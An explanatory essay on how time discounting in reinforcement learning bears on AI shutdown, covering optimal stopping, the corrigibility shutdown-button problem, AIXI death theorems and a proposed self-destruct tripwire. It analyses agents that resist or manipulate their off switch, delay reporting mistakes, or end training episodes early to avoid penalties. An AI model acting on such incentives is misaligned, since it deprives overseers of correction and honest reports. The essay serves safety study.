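# Time-discounted reward and shutdown: would an impatient AI agent finish early and switch itself off?

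## What do discounting and switching off mean for an artificial agent?

Time discounting means giving a result less weight the later it arrives. Economists use it to describe how people weigh the present against the future. Computer scientists write it into the objectives of artificial agents, which are programs that observe their surroundings and choose actions that affect what happens next. An agent that discounts steeply gives a lot of weight to the next minute and almost none to next year. Some people who worry about powerful AI have wondered whether this impatience could be a safety feature. Perhaps an impatient agent would do its job quickly, see no point in polishing the result, and have no objection to being off afterwards. That depends on what the agent discounts and how much it values being off.

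### The discounted sum

The usual setting is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook lays out the framework in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward and finds itself in a new state. The rewards define the task. For chess, the natural choice is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end.

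If the task has a last step, the agent can add up its rewards. If it has none, the total may be infinite, and the agent can't compare its options by comparing infinite totals. Suppose an agent plays go for ever, gaining 1 point for each win and losing 1 for each defeat. Slow games take an hour and it wins 70% of them; quick games take twenty minutes and it wins 60%. Quick play earns 0.6 points an hour and slow play earns 0.4, yet both totals are infinite, so adding up the points doesn't show that quick play is better. Suppose the agent can also take lessons. Each week of lessons takes away 50 points and keeps it from playing, but turns 1% of its losses into wins. Because that improvement lasts for ever and the sacrifice is finite, another week of lessons always looks worthwhile, and the agent never gets back to playing.

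Discounting repairs this. The agent maximises

R_0 + γR_1 + γ²R_2 + … = Σ γ^t R_t,

where R_t is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. (Where chance plays a part, the agent maximises the expected value of this sum.) With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the endless gain from a week of lessons now has a finite price that the agent can set against the cost.

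In continuous time, a reward after a delay t has the weight e^(−rt), where r is the discount rate. This matches discounting by γ per step when γ = e^(−r). A higher r means a more impatient agent. The half-life, the delay that halves a reward's weight, equals ln 2 / r and is often easier to think about than r or γ. For γ = 0.99 per step, r is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01005 per step, and the half-life is 0.693/0.01005, or about 69 steps. A reward 138 steps away then counts for a quarter of its undiscounted value, and one 690 steps away for about a thousandth. Some machine-learning papers call γ itself the "discount rate", so the term can refer to either number.

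How long a half-life measured in steps lasts in clock time depends on the length of each step. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* notes that a step can be any stage of decision-making and need not be a fixed interval. A half-life of sixty-nine steps is about seven seconds for a controller that acts ten times a second, and more than two months for a system that makes one decision a day.

### Valuing the present, or only acting as if

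Two agents can show the same preference for early rewards for different reasons. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) use "time discounting" for any reason people care less about a later consequence, including uncertainty about whether it will come at all, and "time preference" for the narrower case of preferring utility now to the same utility later. The discounted sum does not separate the two. When Paul Samuelson proposed the economists' version of this sum in 1937, he combined all the psychological motives that earlier writers had discussed into one parameter. He did not claim that people behave this way, and called the assumption "completely arbitrary".

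For artificial agents, the corresponding distinction is between intrinsic discounting, which is part of what the agent values for its own sake, and instrumental discounting, which stands in for something else. The simplest example of something else is risk. Suppose an agent cares equally about all times, but there is a 1% chance at each step that everything ends and no more reward arrives. The chance of survival after t steps is 0.99^t, so the agent's expected total reward is Σ 0.99^t R_t, the same sum that an intrinsic discounter with γ = 0.99 would maximise.

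The risk-driven agent and the intrinsic discounter behave differently once they can reduce the risk. If the chance of ending falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, the half-life of the risk-driven agent's weights on future reward rises from 69 steps to about 693, while the intrinsic discounter's weights don't change. The risk-driven agent gains from reducing the risk. If the risk is that people might switch it off, what makes it seem impatient also gives it a motive to stop them. John Rae had noticed the same pattern in people by 1834, in a passage that Frederick and colleagues reprint. He observed that sailors and soldiers spend freely, and that people who are lavish in unhealthy climates live economically once they move to healthy parts of Europe. When behaviour changes with the danger in this way, at least some of the discounting was instrumental.

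Interest can make a patient agent look impatient. An agent that can invest will prefer 100 dollars today to 100 dollars next year, even if it cares only about its wealth at the end of the century, because money received earlier has longer to grow.

Of the things that stand in for discounting, limited foresight has caused the most stubborn arguments. In an old forum dispute about whether a chess program discounts the future, one side said that it obviously does. They argued that weak programs examine only the part of the game tree close to the current position, so they fall for sacrifices, fail to make good ones, and behave as though short-term gains counted for more. They added that programs prefer a checkmate in twenty moves to one in a hundred. The other side replied that the aim in chess is to win, and that a win in fifty moves is worth as much as a win in five. On this view, a program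 that searches too shallowly still aims to win but estimates its chances poorly.

The second side seems right about the shallow search. If the program becomes less short-sighted when given more computing power, the short-sightedness was never part of its values. More computing power would not remove the preference for a quick checkmate, however, because that preference comes from the discount factor. With rewards of +1, 0 and −1 for a win, a draw and a loss, mate in twenty and mate in a hundred score the same when γ = 1, but about 0.82 and 0.37 when γ = 0.99 per move. A programmer may have added the preference for a purely practical reason, such as keeping the program from dawdling in a won position, but it is intrinsic to the program once it is part of the scoring rule.

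In machine learning, engineers often choose the discount factor, γ, to make training work. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that γ should ideally come from the task, but that a lower γ gives noticeably more stable results with neural networks, even when the objective includes no discounting. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats γ as a regulariser, a way to keep a learning system from fitting limited data too closely, and has a separate "evaluation discount factor" for the goal. *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* (2021) notes that the γ used to estimate values in training often differs from the γ in the objective researchers use to judge the result. It gives 0.99 as the most common setting in many MuJoCo tasks, which simulate controlling a body. So a γ of 0.99 in the training code is weak evidence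 that the trained system gives half as much weight to what happens 69 steps later as to what happens now.

Proposals to use impatience for safety need it to be intrinsic, and some need it to be very strong. *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences*, a short post on AI control, mentions agent designs with discount rates of 90% per second, chosen either to keep the sum of discounted rewards finite or to guarantee a short horizon. If that rate means a reward loses nine tenths of its weight with each second of delay, the weight halves about every 0.3 seconds.

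### What being off is worth

In the textbook framework, an episode such as a game or a trip through a maze ends in a terminal state, and then the environment resets. Shutdown resembles a terminal state without the reset. The agent cannot leave it and takes no further actions. Modellers usually assign a reward of 0 to every step spent there, so the value of being off is also 0, whatever the discount factor γ is.

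Assigning a value of zero to being off is a choice, and it can determine whether the agent switches itself off. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a common way to train an agent to escape from a maze, which is to give it a reward of −1 for every step before it gets out. This penalty makes the agent hurry even when γ = 1, so hurrying alone doesn't prove that an agent discounts. If the exit is blocked, γ is 0.99 and the agent has an off switch, staying on for ever is worth −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100 and being off is worth 0, so the agent switches itself off. Now suppose that every reward it receives while on is raised by 2 and γ stays at 0.99. This adds 200 to the value of every way of wandering through the maze for ever, so their ranking doesn't change. But staying on is now worth +100, and the agent will give up reward to avoid being switched off.

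Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) ran into the same difficulty in *Corrigibility* when they tried to write a shutdown button into an agent's objective. Their agent acts once, sees whether its programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. If they have not pressed it, an ordinary utility function scores the outcome. If they have, the agent gets a high constant for shutting down and a low one for anything else. Any high constant above the low one makes the agent obey after the press, but the size of the high constant matters a great deal before the press.

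Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent's ordinary work is worth 10, the button has a one-half chance of being pressed, and the agent can give up 1 to guarantee either outcome. If shutdown is worth 2, leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, while blocking it is worth 9. If shutdown is worth 18, leaving the button alone is worth 14, while getting it pressed is worth 17. The agent has no reason to interfere only when shutdown is worth close to 10. For their simple model, Soares and colleagues suggest setting the reward for shutdown equal to the most the agent could get if the button isn't pressed. The designer has to choose this value, since it doesn't follow from how patient the agent is.

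It also matters whether the agent switches itself off or lets others do it. Take a robot whose task is to make coffee. Once the cup is on the table, the task is finished and brings no more reward. The robot may then idle, staying on and doing little, but still able to act if something worth doing comes up. Its continuation value is the highest discounted reward it can expect from staying on. If it switches itself off, it gives up that value and gets the value of shutdown instead. To let others switch it off, it only has to leave them free to do so, and it may never use the switch itself.

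An agent that strongly wants to be shut down may still behave badly. Soares and colleagues warn that if it cannot press its own off-button, it might deliberately cause harm to get its programmers to press it. Goldstein and Robinson's *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), which defends building agents that want to be shut down, replies that an agent with access to its own off-button will simply press it.

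An agent is shutdown-averse if it would give up some reward to stay on, shutdown-seeking if it would give up some to be off, and shutdown-indifferent if it would give up none for either. Saying that an agent "wants" or "prefers" something need not imply that it has an inner life. For readers who dislike these words, Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, suggests saying instead that the agent acts as if it wants the thing.

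### The shutdown problem

Many present-day systems do not raise this puzzle. Thornley's example is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which does not know that people could switch it off and cannot stop them. The puzzle arises with an agent that has a goal, knows about its off switch and can interfere with it. Stuart Russell's remark applies to such an agent: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Even without a fear of death or an instinct for survival, staying on is useful to the robot as a means, because it must be on to collect its reward.

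Soares and colleagues stated the resulting design problem in 2015 as a list of five requirements on the agent's utility function:

1. It must give the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It must give no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It must give no incentive to cause the press.
4. It must lead the agent to build successors, meaning later versions of itself or other systems that act for it, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
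5. In all other respects, the agent should pursue its ordinary goal.

They knew of no solution that met all five. Thornley has a shorter version, in which the agent must shut down when someone presses the button, must not try to prevent or cause the press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. The last condition makes the problem hard, since an agent that did nothing would easily meet the others. In his model, the agent can leave the button alone, so that people keep full control over it, try to lower the chance of a press, or try to raise that chance.

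Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions whether this is the right goal and whether it is so hard to achieve. He replaces the button with any request to shut down, and he drops the rule that the agent must not cause such a request, because an agent about to do serious damage perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. He also argues that the existing arguments that the problem is hard rest on assumptions that need more defence, such as the assumption that the agent will care little about what people want even after they have told it emphatically.

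Discounting is relevant because one of Thornley's theorems links an agent's patience to how much it will sacrifice to manipulate its shutdown button. This raises the question of whether impatience would help. The hope that it would tends to combine three separate claims.

- **Discounting hastens completion.** This compares an earlier reward with a later one, both of which the agent collects while it is on. It is a claim about when the coffee arrives and how long the robot spends improving it.
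- **Discounting makes the agent prefer to be off.** This compares being on with being off, so it needs a value for shutdown as well as a value for γ. The blocked maze gave opposite answers at the same discount factor.
- **Discounting makes the agent safe.** This is about what happens to people and to the world, which the agent's rewards may not track at all. A robot that snatches a stranger's cup because brewing takes too long has finished early, and it may even switch itself off afterwards.

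## When does a discounting agent stop improving its work?

An agent that doesn't discount may never have a reason to finish. If another hour of checking makes a report slightly better, and delivering it an hour later doesn't reduce its value to the agent, the agent does best by always taking the extra hour. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) describes an AI whose task is to clean the dust from exactly one room, and which might consume a large share of the world's resources rechecking its work to remove any possibility of error. Discounting gives the agent a reason to stop, because each hour of delay reduces the weight of the entire reward, while each hour of extra work usually adds less than the one before.

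### The rule for a single delivery

Mathematicians call a choice between acting now and waiting an optimal stopping problem. Let Q(t) be the reward the agent gets if it delivers at time t. It gets this reward once, and for now nothing else it does brings reward or costs anything. At the start, the prospect of delivering at time t is worth

V(t) = Q(t) e^(−rt).

Waiting a little longer adds reward at the rate Q′, because the work gets better, and loses value at the rate rQ, because the reward comes later. The agent should therefore go on while Q′ is greater than rQ, and stop when

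Q′/Q = r.

The left side, Q′/Q, is the proportional rate of improvement. An agent with a discount rate of 0.1 per day stops once another day's work would make the result less than about 10% better. Scaling up the rewards doesn't change when the agent delivers, because multiplying every reward by a million multiplies both Q′ and Q by a million.

Economists worked out this rule for goods such as wine and timber, which gain value while their owner waits. Suppose a barrel of wine would sell for 90 shillings after three years, 100 after four, 110 after five and 120 after six. At a discount rate of 0.1 per year, selling after four years is worth 67.0 shillings today, and selling after three or five is worth about 66.7. At a rate of 0.09, the owner does best to sell after five years. The owner may discount only because money earns interest, but the calculation is the same for an impatient agent.

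The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell used both examples in 1901. He called the rule "Jevons's well-known formula", after William Stanley Jevons, according to HET Website's *Wicksell's Optimal Production Period*. Rosser (2005), in *Complexities of Dynamic Forest Management Policies*, credits Irving Fisher with the 1907 version for trees, which is to cut the tree when its growth rate has fallen to the rate of interest. Helmedag (2018) calls it the "Jevons/Fisher" rule. *The Growth Period Decision* applies the same models to any asset whose value rises with time, including cattle. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, also find the rule in biology and reinforcement learning, and state it as waiting while the growth rate of the reward exceeds the discount rate.

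For a single positive reward, a more impatient agent never delivers later than a more patient one. Given any two delivery dates, raising the discount rate r shrinks the value of the later one by a larger factor, so it can make the agent switch from the later date to the earlier one, but not the reverse. HET Website reaches the same conclusion with calculus for work that improves smoothly.

When work improves in jumps, the agent has to consider later improvements even after the rate of improvement falls below its discount rate. Suppose a report is worth 0.6 on day 2 and gets no better until day 10, when the results of an experiment make it worth 1. On day 2 the rate of improvement is zero, which is below any discount rate. But waiting for the experiment is still better if e^(−8r) is greater than 0.6, where r is the discount rate. This holds when r is below about 0.064 per day, or a half-life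 above about 11 days. Agents with a lower discount rate than this deliver on day 10 and those with a higher one deliver on day 2, so no discount rate leads to delivery in between.

The rule also assumes that the agent gains from delivering its work. Discounting makes a penalty less bad the later it comes, so an impatient agent puts penalties off. Tannira and Bettencourt show that if a loss grows more slowly than the discount rate, the agent postpones it forever. Suppose an agent would lose one point for reporting a mistake now, and the penalty grows by 5% a day until it reports. With r = 0.1 per day, the agent currently values reporting in thirty days as only about 0.22 times as bad as reporting now. Impatience can therefore lead an agent to deliver a report sooner but delay admitting that it contains an error.

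### How much sooner?

To put numbers on the rule, take work whose quality starts at 0 and approaches 1:

Q(t) = 1 − e^(−kt).

The constant k measures how fast the work improves. With k = 1 per day, each day of work closes about 63% of the remaining gap to perfection. Here Q′ = ke^(−kt), so the rule becomes

ke^(−kt) = r(1 − e^(−kt)),

which gives e^(−kt) = r/(k + r), and therefore

t* = (1/k) ln(1 + k/r).

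The quality at that moment is k/(k + r). For k = 1 per day, the results are:

| Discount rate r, per day | Half-life | Delivery time | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 days | 4.6 days | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 days | 2.4 days | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.69 days | 0.7 days | 0.50 |

Even the agent with a half-life of 69 days finishes in less than five days, because by then there is almost nothing left to improve. Making it ten times more patient, with r = 0.001, adds only 2.3 days and brings the quality to 0.999. For this task, any discount rate above zero is enough to make the agent stop improving its work, although the delivery time grows without limit as r approaches zero.

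Strong impatience lowers the quality of the agent's work. To reach quality 0.9 or better on this task, the agent needs r to be at most k/9, which for k = 1 per day means a half-life of at least 6.2 days. An agent with r = 0.1 per day meets that condition, but on a slower job with k = 0.01 per day it hands in work of quality 0.09 after about nine and a half days, when a patient agent would have worked for months. If a designer uses one discount rate for many tasks, it will hardly affect the agent's work on short tasks but will make it stop far too early on long ones.

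When the agent stops depends on the shape of the improvement as well as its speed. Tannira and Bettencourt show that if quality rises by the same amount each day without limit, so that Q(t) = at for some constant a, the rule gives t* = 1/r. Discount rates of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 per day then lead to delivery after 100 days, 10 days and 1 day. Patience makes a much bigger difference here because more time always improves the work.

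Tannira and Bettencourt point out that slower growth in the reward has the same effect on behaviour as faster discounting. This makes it hard to work out how patient an agent is from when it finishes. An agent that hands in its report after an hour may be very impatient, or it may not know how to improve it. To tell which, an observer would have to know how much improvement the agent expected from another hour.

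### When working time costs something

Now add a running cost c, a penalty the agent receives for each unit of time it stays on, and suppose that the agent goes off as soon as it delivers. Waiting now loses rQ through delay and c through the running cost, so the agent stops when

Q′ = rQ + c.

For the same task as before, the delivery time becomes

t* = (1/k) ln((k + r)/(r + c)).

With k = 1, a time penalty of c = 0.1 and no discounting, the agent delivers after 2.3 days at quality 0.90. This is almost the same result as with r = 0.1 and no time penalty. With both r and c at 0.1, it delivers after 1.7 days at quality 0.82. So a designer who only wants the agent to finish sooner can get the same effect from a small time penalty, without making the agent care less about the future.

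This result depends partly on the assumption that the agent shuts down at delivery. If it stays on afterwards and keeps incurring the running penalty c, delivering sooner doesn't reduce the total penalty, and the original rule Q′ = rQ applies again. The penalty then gives the agent a reason to switch off, but that decision is separate from when to deliver.

A running cost can also make an impatient agent refuse a task. Suppose a task gives no reward until day 10, then a reward of 1, with a running cost of 0.05 per day. With r = 0.1, the reward is worth 0.37 at the start and the cost 0.32, so the agent takes the task. With r = 0.2, the reward is worth 0.14 and the cost 0.22, so it doesn't. Without the running cost, both agents would do the task if they had nothing else to do, since even a heavily discounted reward is better than none.

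Rewards for time spent working have the opposite effect. Standing forests provide benefits such as hunting and carbon storage. Rosser explains, following Richard Hartman's 1976 work, that if these benefits are large enough, the owner may do best never to cut the trees. Suppose our agent earns 0.05 per day for working, perhaps because its designers reward visible effort. With k = 1 and r = 0.1, it now delivers after 3.1 days instead of 2.4. If it earns 0.1 per day, it never delivers, because those daily rewards, continued forever, are worth 0.1/0.1 = 1, as much as a perfect report could bring.

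### A queue of tasks

Many agents have another task waiting. Suppose that as soon as the agent delivers one report it can begin another just like it, and so on for ever. If each report takes time T, the whole series is worth

Q(T)(e^(−rT) + e^(−2rT) + …) = Q(T)/(e^(rT) − 1).

The best T satisfies

Q′/Q = r/(1 − e^(−rT)).

The right side is greater than r, so the agent stops earlier than it would if it had only one report to write, when its work is still improving faster. This is because an extra hour on this report also delays every later one.

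In forestry this is the problem of when to cut trees if the owner will replant. It is named after Martin Faustmann, a German forester who in 1849 worked out the value of land that produces one crop of timber after another. The English version of his article is *Calculation of the value which forest land and immature stands possess* (1995). Viitala (2016), in *The emergence and early development of forest resource economic thought*, traces the essential idea to the English land surveyor John Richards in 1730, and finds that another German forester, Gottlob König, was the first to derive the best harvest age by comparing marginal gains and losses. Lozada (2019), in *Notes on Timber Economics*, derives both rules and proves that replanting shortens the wait.

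His version includes a cost for each harvest, and the reports need one as well. Without it, an agent with Q = 1 − e^(−kT) would do best to hand in an endless stream of nearly worthless reports, because quality rises fastest at the very beginning. Suppose, then, that each delivery costs 0.1, perhaps for the time of the person who reads it. With k = 1 per day, the best delivery times are:

| Discount rate r, per day | One report | Quality | Endless reports | Quality of each |
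|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.7 days | 0.99 | 0.53 days | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 days | 0.92 | 0.51 days | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.8 days | 0.55 | 0.38 days | 0.32 |

A hundredfold change in the discount rate shifts the delivery time by almost four days when the agent has a single report to write, but by less than four hours when it has a queue. With a queue, the agent hurries mainly because finishing one report lets it start the next. Lozada shows that as the discount rate falls to zero, the owner cuts the trees when their current growth equals their average growth over the rotation. For the reports, this means that a perfectly patient agent maximises its net reward per day by producing quick, mediocre work.

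The timing of rewards within each round can also matter. Rosser describes a forest in western Montana where cattle graze best among young trees, before the canopy closes. Including the value of grazing lowers the best harvest age from 76 years to 73, because cutting sooner restores the good pasture sooner. An agent that gets most of its reward for starting new projects would have a similar reason to abandon old ones.

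The go player from the discussion of infinite totals faces the same choice between speed and quality. In a quick game, it scores half as many points on average as in a slow one, but saves forty minutes by finishing in a third of the time. If it has only one game to play, the slow game is better unless the player's discounting half-life is under forty minutes. If another game always follows, the quick game is better at every discount rate. The player then plays three times as many games and never runs out of them, so finishing each one early doesn't bring it any closer to switching itself off.

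### Improving itself before it works

Discounting also limits how many weeks of lessons the go player takes. If it plays quick games round the clock, it loses about 151 points by taking a first week of lessons, counting the fee and the games it misses, and gains about 4 extra points in every later week. The first week is worth taking only if the player's half-life is longer than about 26 weeks.

If the half-life is 69 weeks, the player takes lessons for about nine months, then stops and only plays from then on. Each lesson removes 1% of the remaining losses, so later lessons help less, while a week away from the board means giving up more wins as the player gets better. If the half-life is ten times as long, the player takes lessons for about four years.

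An AI agent that can improve its own abilities has a similar choice, except that its gains may compound. Salib reports that most forecasts of AI risk assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so as far as it could, since greater ability helps with almost any goal. A simple model shows when discounting would stop it. Suppose that the agent's capability starts at 1 and grows at a constant rate g while it invests in itself, so that after time T it has reached e^(gT). It earns nothing during this time. When it stops investing, it earns reward at a rate equal to its capability, for ever. Its total discounted reward is

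∫ e^(gT) e^(−rt) dt from T to infinity = e^((g−r)T)/r.

If r is greater than g, the discounted reward falls as T rises, and the agent starts work at once. If g is greater than r, the discounted reward rises without limit, so there is no best date to stop because a later one is always better. An agent that keeps postponing for this reason never earns anything. If the two rates are equal, every date is equally good.

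The agent keeps investing if its capability doubles in less time than its discounting half-life. With a half-life of ten days, waiting ten days halves the weight of the later reward. If capability doubles every five days, the same wait multiplies the reward by four, so its discounted value doubles. If capability doubles every twenty days, the wait multiplies the reward by only about 1.4, and the agent would rather start work. Whether a discount rate is high or low therefore depends on how fast the agent can improve. An agent that doubles its capability every week would keep investing even with a half-life of ten days, which would seem very impatient on the scale of a human career.

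Smaller investments can be worthwhile even for agents that look impatient. Tannira and Bettencourt treat experimentation as a form of investment. In their model, an agent has a reliable method that gives a fixed reward at each step, and a new method whose reward is either always 1 or always 0. A single trial reveals which. Suppose the reliable method gives 0.5 and the new one has a 20% chance of being good. Trying the new method lowers the expected reward in the first step by 0.3, but there is a 20% chance that the agent then gains an extra 0.5 at every later step. By their formula, the trial is worthwhile if γ is above 0.75, which is a half-life of 2.4 steps. With γ = 0.99, a 1% chance that the new method works is enough.

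Constant growth forever is an extreme assumption, and without it the agent usually stops investing at some point. Suppose that the growth rate starts at 0.2 per day, fast enough to double capability in three and a half days, and that this rate halves every ten days. An agent with r = 0.1 invests for ten days, until the growth rate has fallen to 0.1, and ends with 4.2 times its initial capability. An agent with r = 0.01 invests for 43 days and reaches 15.5 times its initial capability, out of a possible 17.9 times. An agent with r above 0.2 doesn't invest at all.

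A ceiling has a similar effect. Let C be the agent's capability and M the most it could ever reach, and suppose that C grows at the rate g(1 − C/M), so that growth slows as the agent nears the ceiling. If r is below g, the agent invests until

C/M = 1 − r/g.

If its discount rate is one tenth of g, the agent stops improving at 90% of the ceiling M, whatever M is. Suppose that M is 1,000 times the agent's starting capability, that capability at first doubles every five days, and that the discounting half-life is fifty days. The agent then stops after about 66 days with 900 times its starting capability, so discounting has made it stop short of the maximum without keeping it weak.

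Living things solve a version of this problem when they grow before they breed. In one model that Tannira and Bettencourt discuss, an animal puts all its energy into growth until the return on further growth falls to its discount rate, which is the sum of its risk of death and the growth rate of the population. It then puts all its energy into reproduction. The switch is this sudden only if reproduction rises in proportion to the energy put into it. If each extra unit of energy adds less reproduction than the last, the animal does better to grow and breed at the same time. An AI agent might also be able to collect reward while it improves. If improving doesn't reduce that reward, the agent has no reason to stop, however impatient it is.

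An agent might hold back from improving itself out of caution as well as impatience. Salib argues that an AI could have the same reason to worry about a more capable successor that people have to worry about AI. The successor might pursue different goals and treat its predecessor as an obstacle. He expects most AIs that can improve themselves to notice this danger before they know how to remove it, and so to hold off. In the growth model, such a danger works like extra discounting. If there is a constant chance h per unit of time that an attempt at improvement goes wrong and the agent loses all its future reward, it continues only while g is greater than r + h. If the agent learns how to build successors that reliably share its goals, h falls towards zero, and an agent that held off only because of the danger would then go ahead.

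## Once the work is done, does the agent prefer to be off?

A robot that has just delivered the coffee strictly prefers to switch itself off only if its continuation value, C, is less than the value of shutdown, S. C is the value of the best plan that keeps the robot on for now, even if it switches off later.

The first case is S = 0. For any γ above 0, every weight γ^t is positive, so discounting can shrink a reward but can't change its sign. If all the remaining rewards are positive, C is positive for every such γ and the agent stays on. If they are all negative, every plan for staying on has a negative total and the agent switches off. For example, a reward of 0.01 per step forever is worth 1 at γ = 0.99 and 0.05 at γ = 0.8, while a penalty of the same size is worth −1 and −0.05. The gain or loss from staying on is larger for the patient agent, but the impatient one makes the same choice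 in each case.

If the designers give the agent a reward of s for every step it spends switched off, the agent compares each R_t with s instead of with 0. The discount factor again makes no difference to its choice as long as the rewards for staying on are all above s or all below s.

An agent that has finished its work can usually idle. If idling carries no penalty, C can't fall below 0, so the agent never strictly prefers to be off, however impatient it is. If it also has nothing left to gain, C is exactly 0 and the agent is shutdown-indifferent. *Self Punishment and Reward Backfill for Deep Q-Learning* (2020) describes the same tie in game-playing agents. When a lost game ends with a reward of 0, the agent can't tell the end of the game from an ordinary moment in which it scores nothing.

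If the rewards are tied like this, something else has to decide, such as the order in which a program lists its options. Even a small chance of more reward breaks the tie. Suppose that at each step there is a one in a thousand chance that somebody orders another coffee, worth 10 to the robot. Waiting is then worth about 0.01 per step, and the robot stays on at any discount factor. Few agents that work among people could be certain that nothing worth doing will ever come up again, so an impatient agent that loses no reward by staying on will probably finish its work and then idle.

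### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a version of this sign condition for AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate. AIXI treats every program that might be producing its observations as a hypothesis, gives simpler programs more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. It can't be built, because no computer could carry out this calculation.

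Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing output at some point, and no algorithm can pick them all out in advance. As a result, the probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next observations may add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call such a defective set of probabilities a semimeasure. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die, where dying means making no more observations and taking no more actions. In symbols, the chance of death after an action is

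L = 1 − Σ ν(e | history, action),

where ν is the agent's model of its environment and the sum runs over every possible next observation e. An agent whose probabilities add up to 0.97 gives itself a 3% chance of dying at this step.

The more familiar model of death is a state that the agent can't leave, in which it receives the same observation and reward forever. Martin and colleagues show that if this reward is 0, every policy has the same value in both models, because moving the missing probability into a death state only adds terms with a reward of 0 to the expected sum. So an agent whose death is modelled as missing probability acts as if death were worth exactly 0, although nobody wrote that number into it and it may have no explicit concept of death.

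The next two theorems are about an agent that already knows how its environment works and always has at least one action whose value isn't zero.

- If rewards are bounded and never negative, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death. Such an action is worth 0, and the action assumed to have a non-zero value must be worth more.
- If rewards are bounded and always negative, the agent takes an action that leads to certain immediate death whenever it has one. Dying is worth 0 and everything else is worth less.

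The proofs require only that the discount weights be positive, so the theorems apply to both patient and impatient agents. Death is the worst possible outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best when they lie between −1 and 0. Martin and colleagues call this surprising because adding the same constant to every reward normally leaves an agent's behaviour unchanged. Here, the constant shifts every reward except the implicit 0 for being dead. The result in the blocked maze changed for the same reason when every reward went up by 2.

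AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, but it never observes its own death, so each step it survives makes it more confident that it is safe. Suppose it starts with two equally likely hypotheses, one in which every step carries a 10% chance of death and one in which no step carries any. After surviving twenty steps, it considers the safe hypothesis about eight times as likely as the dangerous one. Martin and colleagues prove that, whatever the true chance of death is on the course AIXI actually follows, its estimate of that chance eventually falls to zero. It can still believe that jumping off a cliff would kill it, provided it never jumps. An agent with only one life therefore can't learn from experience what being off is worth, and has to get that value from its design.

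### Does the missing probability mean death?

Hutter has since questioned this interpretation. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of death. It may mean only that some of the agent's hypotheses have stopped making predictions. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating it as ignorance about what comes next, and they study an agent that assumes the worst about what it doesn't know.

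If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst that can follow is a reward of 0 forever, so the pessimistic agent gives every policy the same value as before. If rewards are always negative, the worst that can follow is the largest penalty forever, so the pessimistic agent would avoid the actions that Martin and colleagues' agent seeks out.

In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, the agent's choice depends on whether the end of the interaction is interpreted as death or ignorance. At each step, the agent can take a safe action that gives a reward of 1, or a perilous one that gives 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Successive rewards have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so always playing safe is worth 1. If the interaction ending means death, always taking the perilous action is worth only 2/3. If it means ignorance, a pessimistic agent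 expects the lowest reward in this environment, which is 1, at every step from then on. Always taking the perilous action is then worth 4/3, and the agent prefers it.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) keeps the death interpretation but describes another way to calculate value that counts only futures in which the agent lives forever. A future in which the agent earns rewards for two steps and then dies adds nothing to the value. Under that rule, a robot that planned to make coffee and then end its own existence would get no credit for the coffee.

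An ordinary off switch doesn't raise this difficulty if the designers include shutdown in the agent's model as an explicit state with a reward of 0. The agent then has no missing probability to interpret, so the simple comparison between C and 0 applies.

### An agent that destroys itself when it becomes capable enough

Since the range of rewards determines whether the agent seeks or avoids death, Martin and colleagues wondered if designers could use it to control an AI. As a potential tripwire, they tentatively propose building an agent that seeks death. Once it became competent enough to destroy itself, it would do so instead of improving itself further towards superintelligence. Other tripwires require the designer to specify a line that the AI must not cross, and a sufficiently intelligent AI may find a way around it. With this one, the designer has no such line to specify or enforce,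 because the agent already seeks to destroy itself.

Martin and colleagues warn that "a suicidal agent will pose a safety risk in itself", and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge. They also caution that agents people can build may behave differently from the incomputable ones they study.

Another problem with the proposal is that the agent self-destructs when it becomes able to, which may have little to do with how dangerous it has become. If all its rewards are negative, the agent prefers to be off from its first step and works only until it can self-destruct. It does no useful work if self-destructing is easy, but if it is difficult, the agent has a reason to become more capable, which is what the tripwire was meant to prevent.

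An impatient agent may prefer to be off and still not learn how to switch itself off. Suppose an agent loses 1 point at every step, and can learn to switch itself off by spending ten steps losing 2 points each instead. At γ = 0.99, its total discounted loss is 100 if it stays on for ever and about 19 if it learns, so it learns. At γ = 0.8, the loss is only 5 if it stays on and about 8.9 if it learns, so it stays on, even though it would switch itself off at once if it already knew how.

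### Agents that end their episodes early

Engineers often run into the sign condition by accident. When a training episode ends, the agent receives no more reward, so ending is worth 0 even if nobody chose that value. Irpan (2018), a machine-learning researcher, describes a coworker who was training an agent to navigate a room. The episode ended if the agent walked out of bounds, with no penalty for doing so. Positive reward was hard to get and negative reward was plentiful, so the agent learned to leave the room as fast as it could. Irpan says he heard the story secondhand and hasn't seen a video of it.

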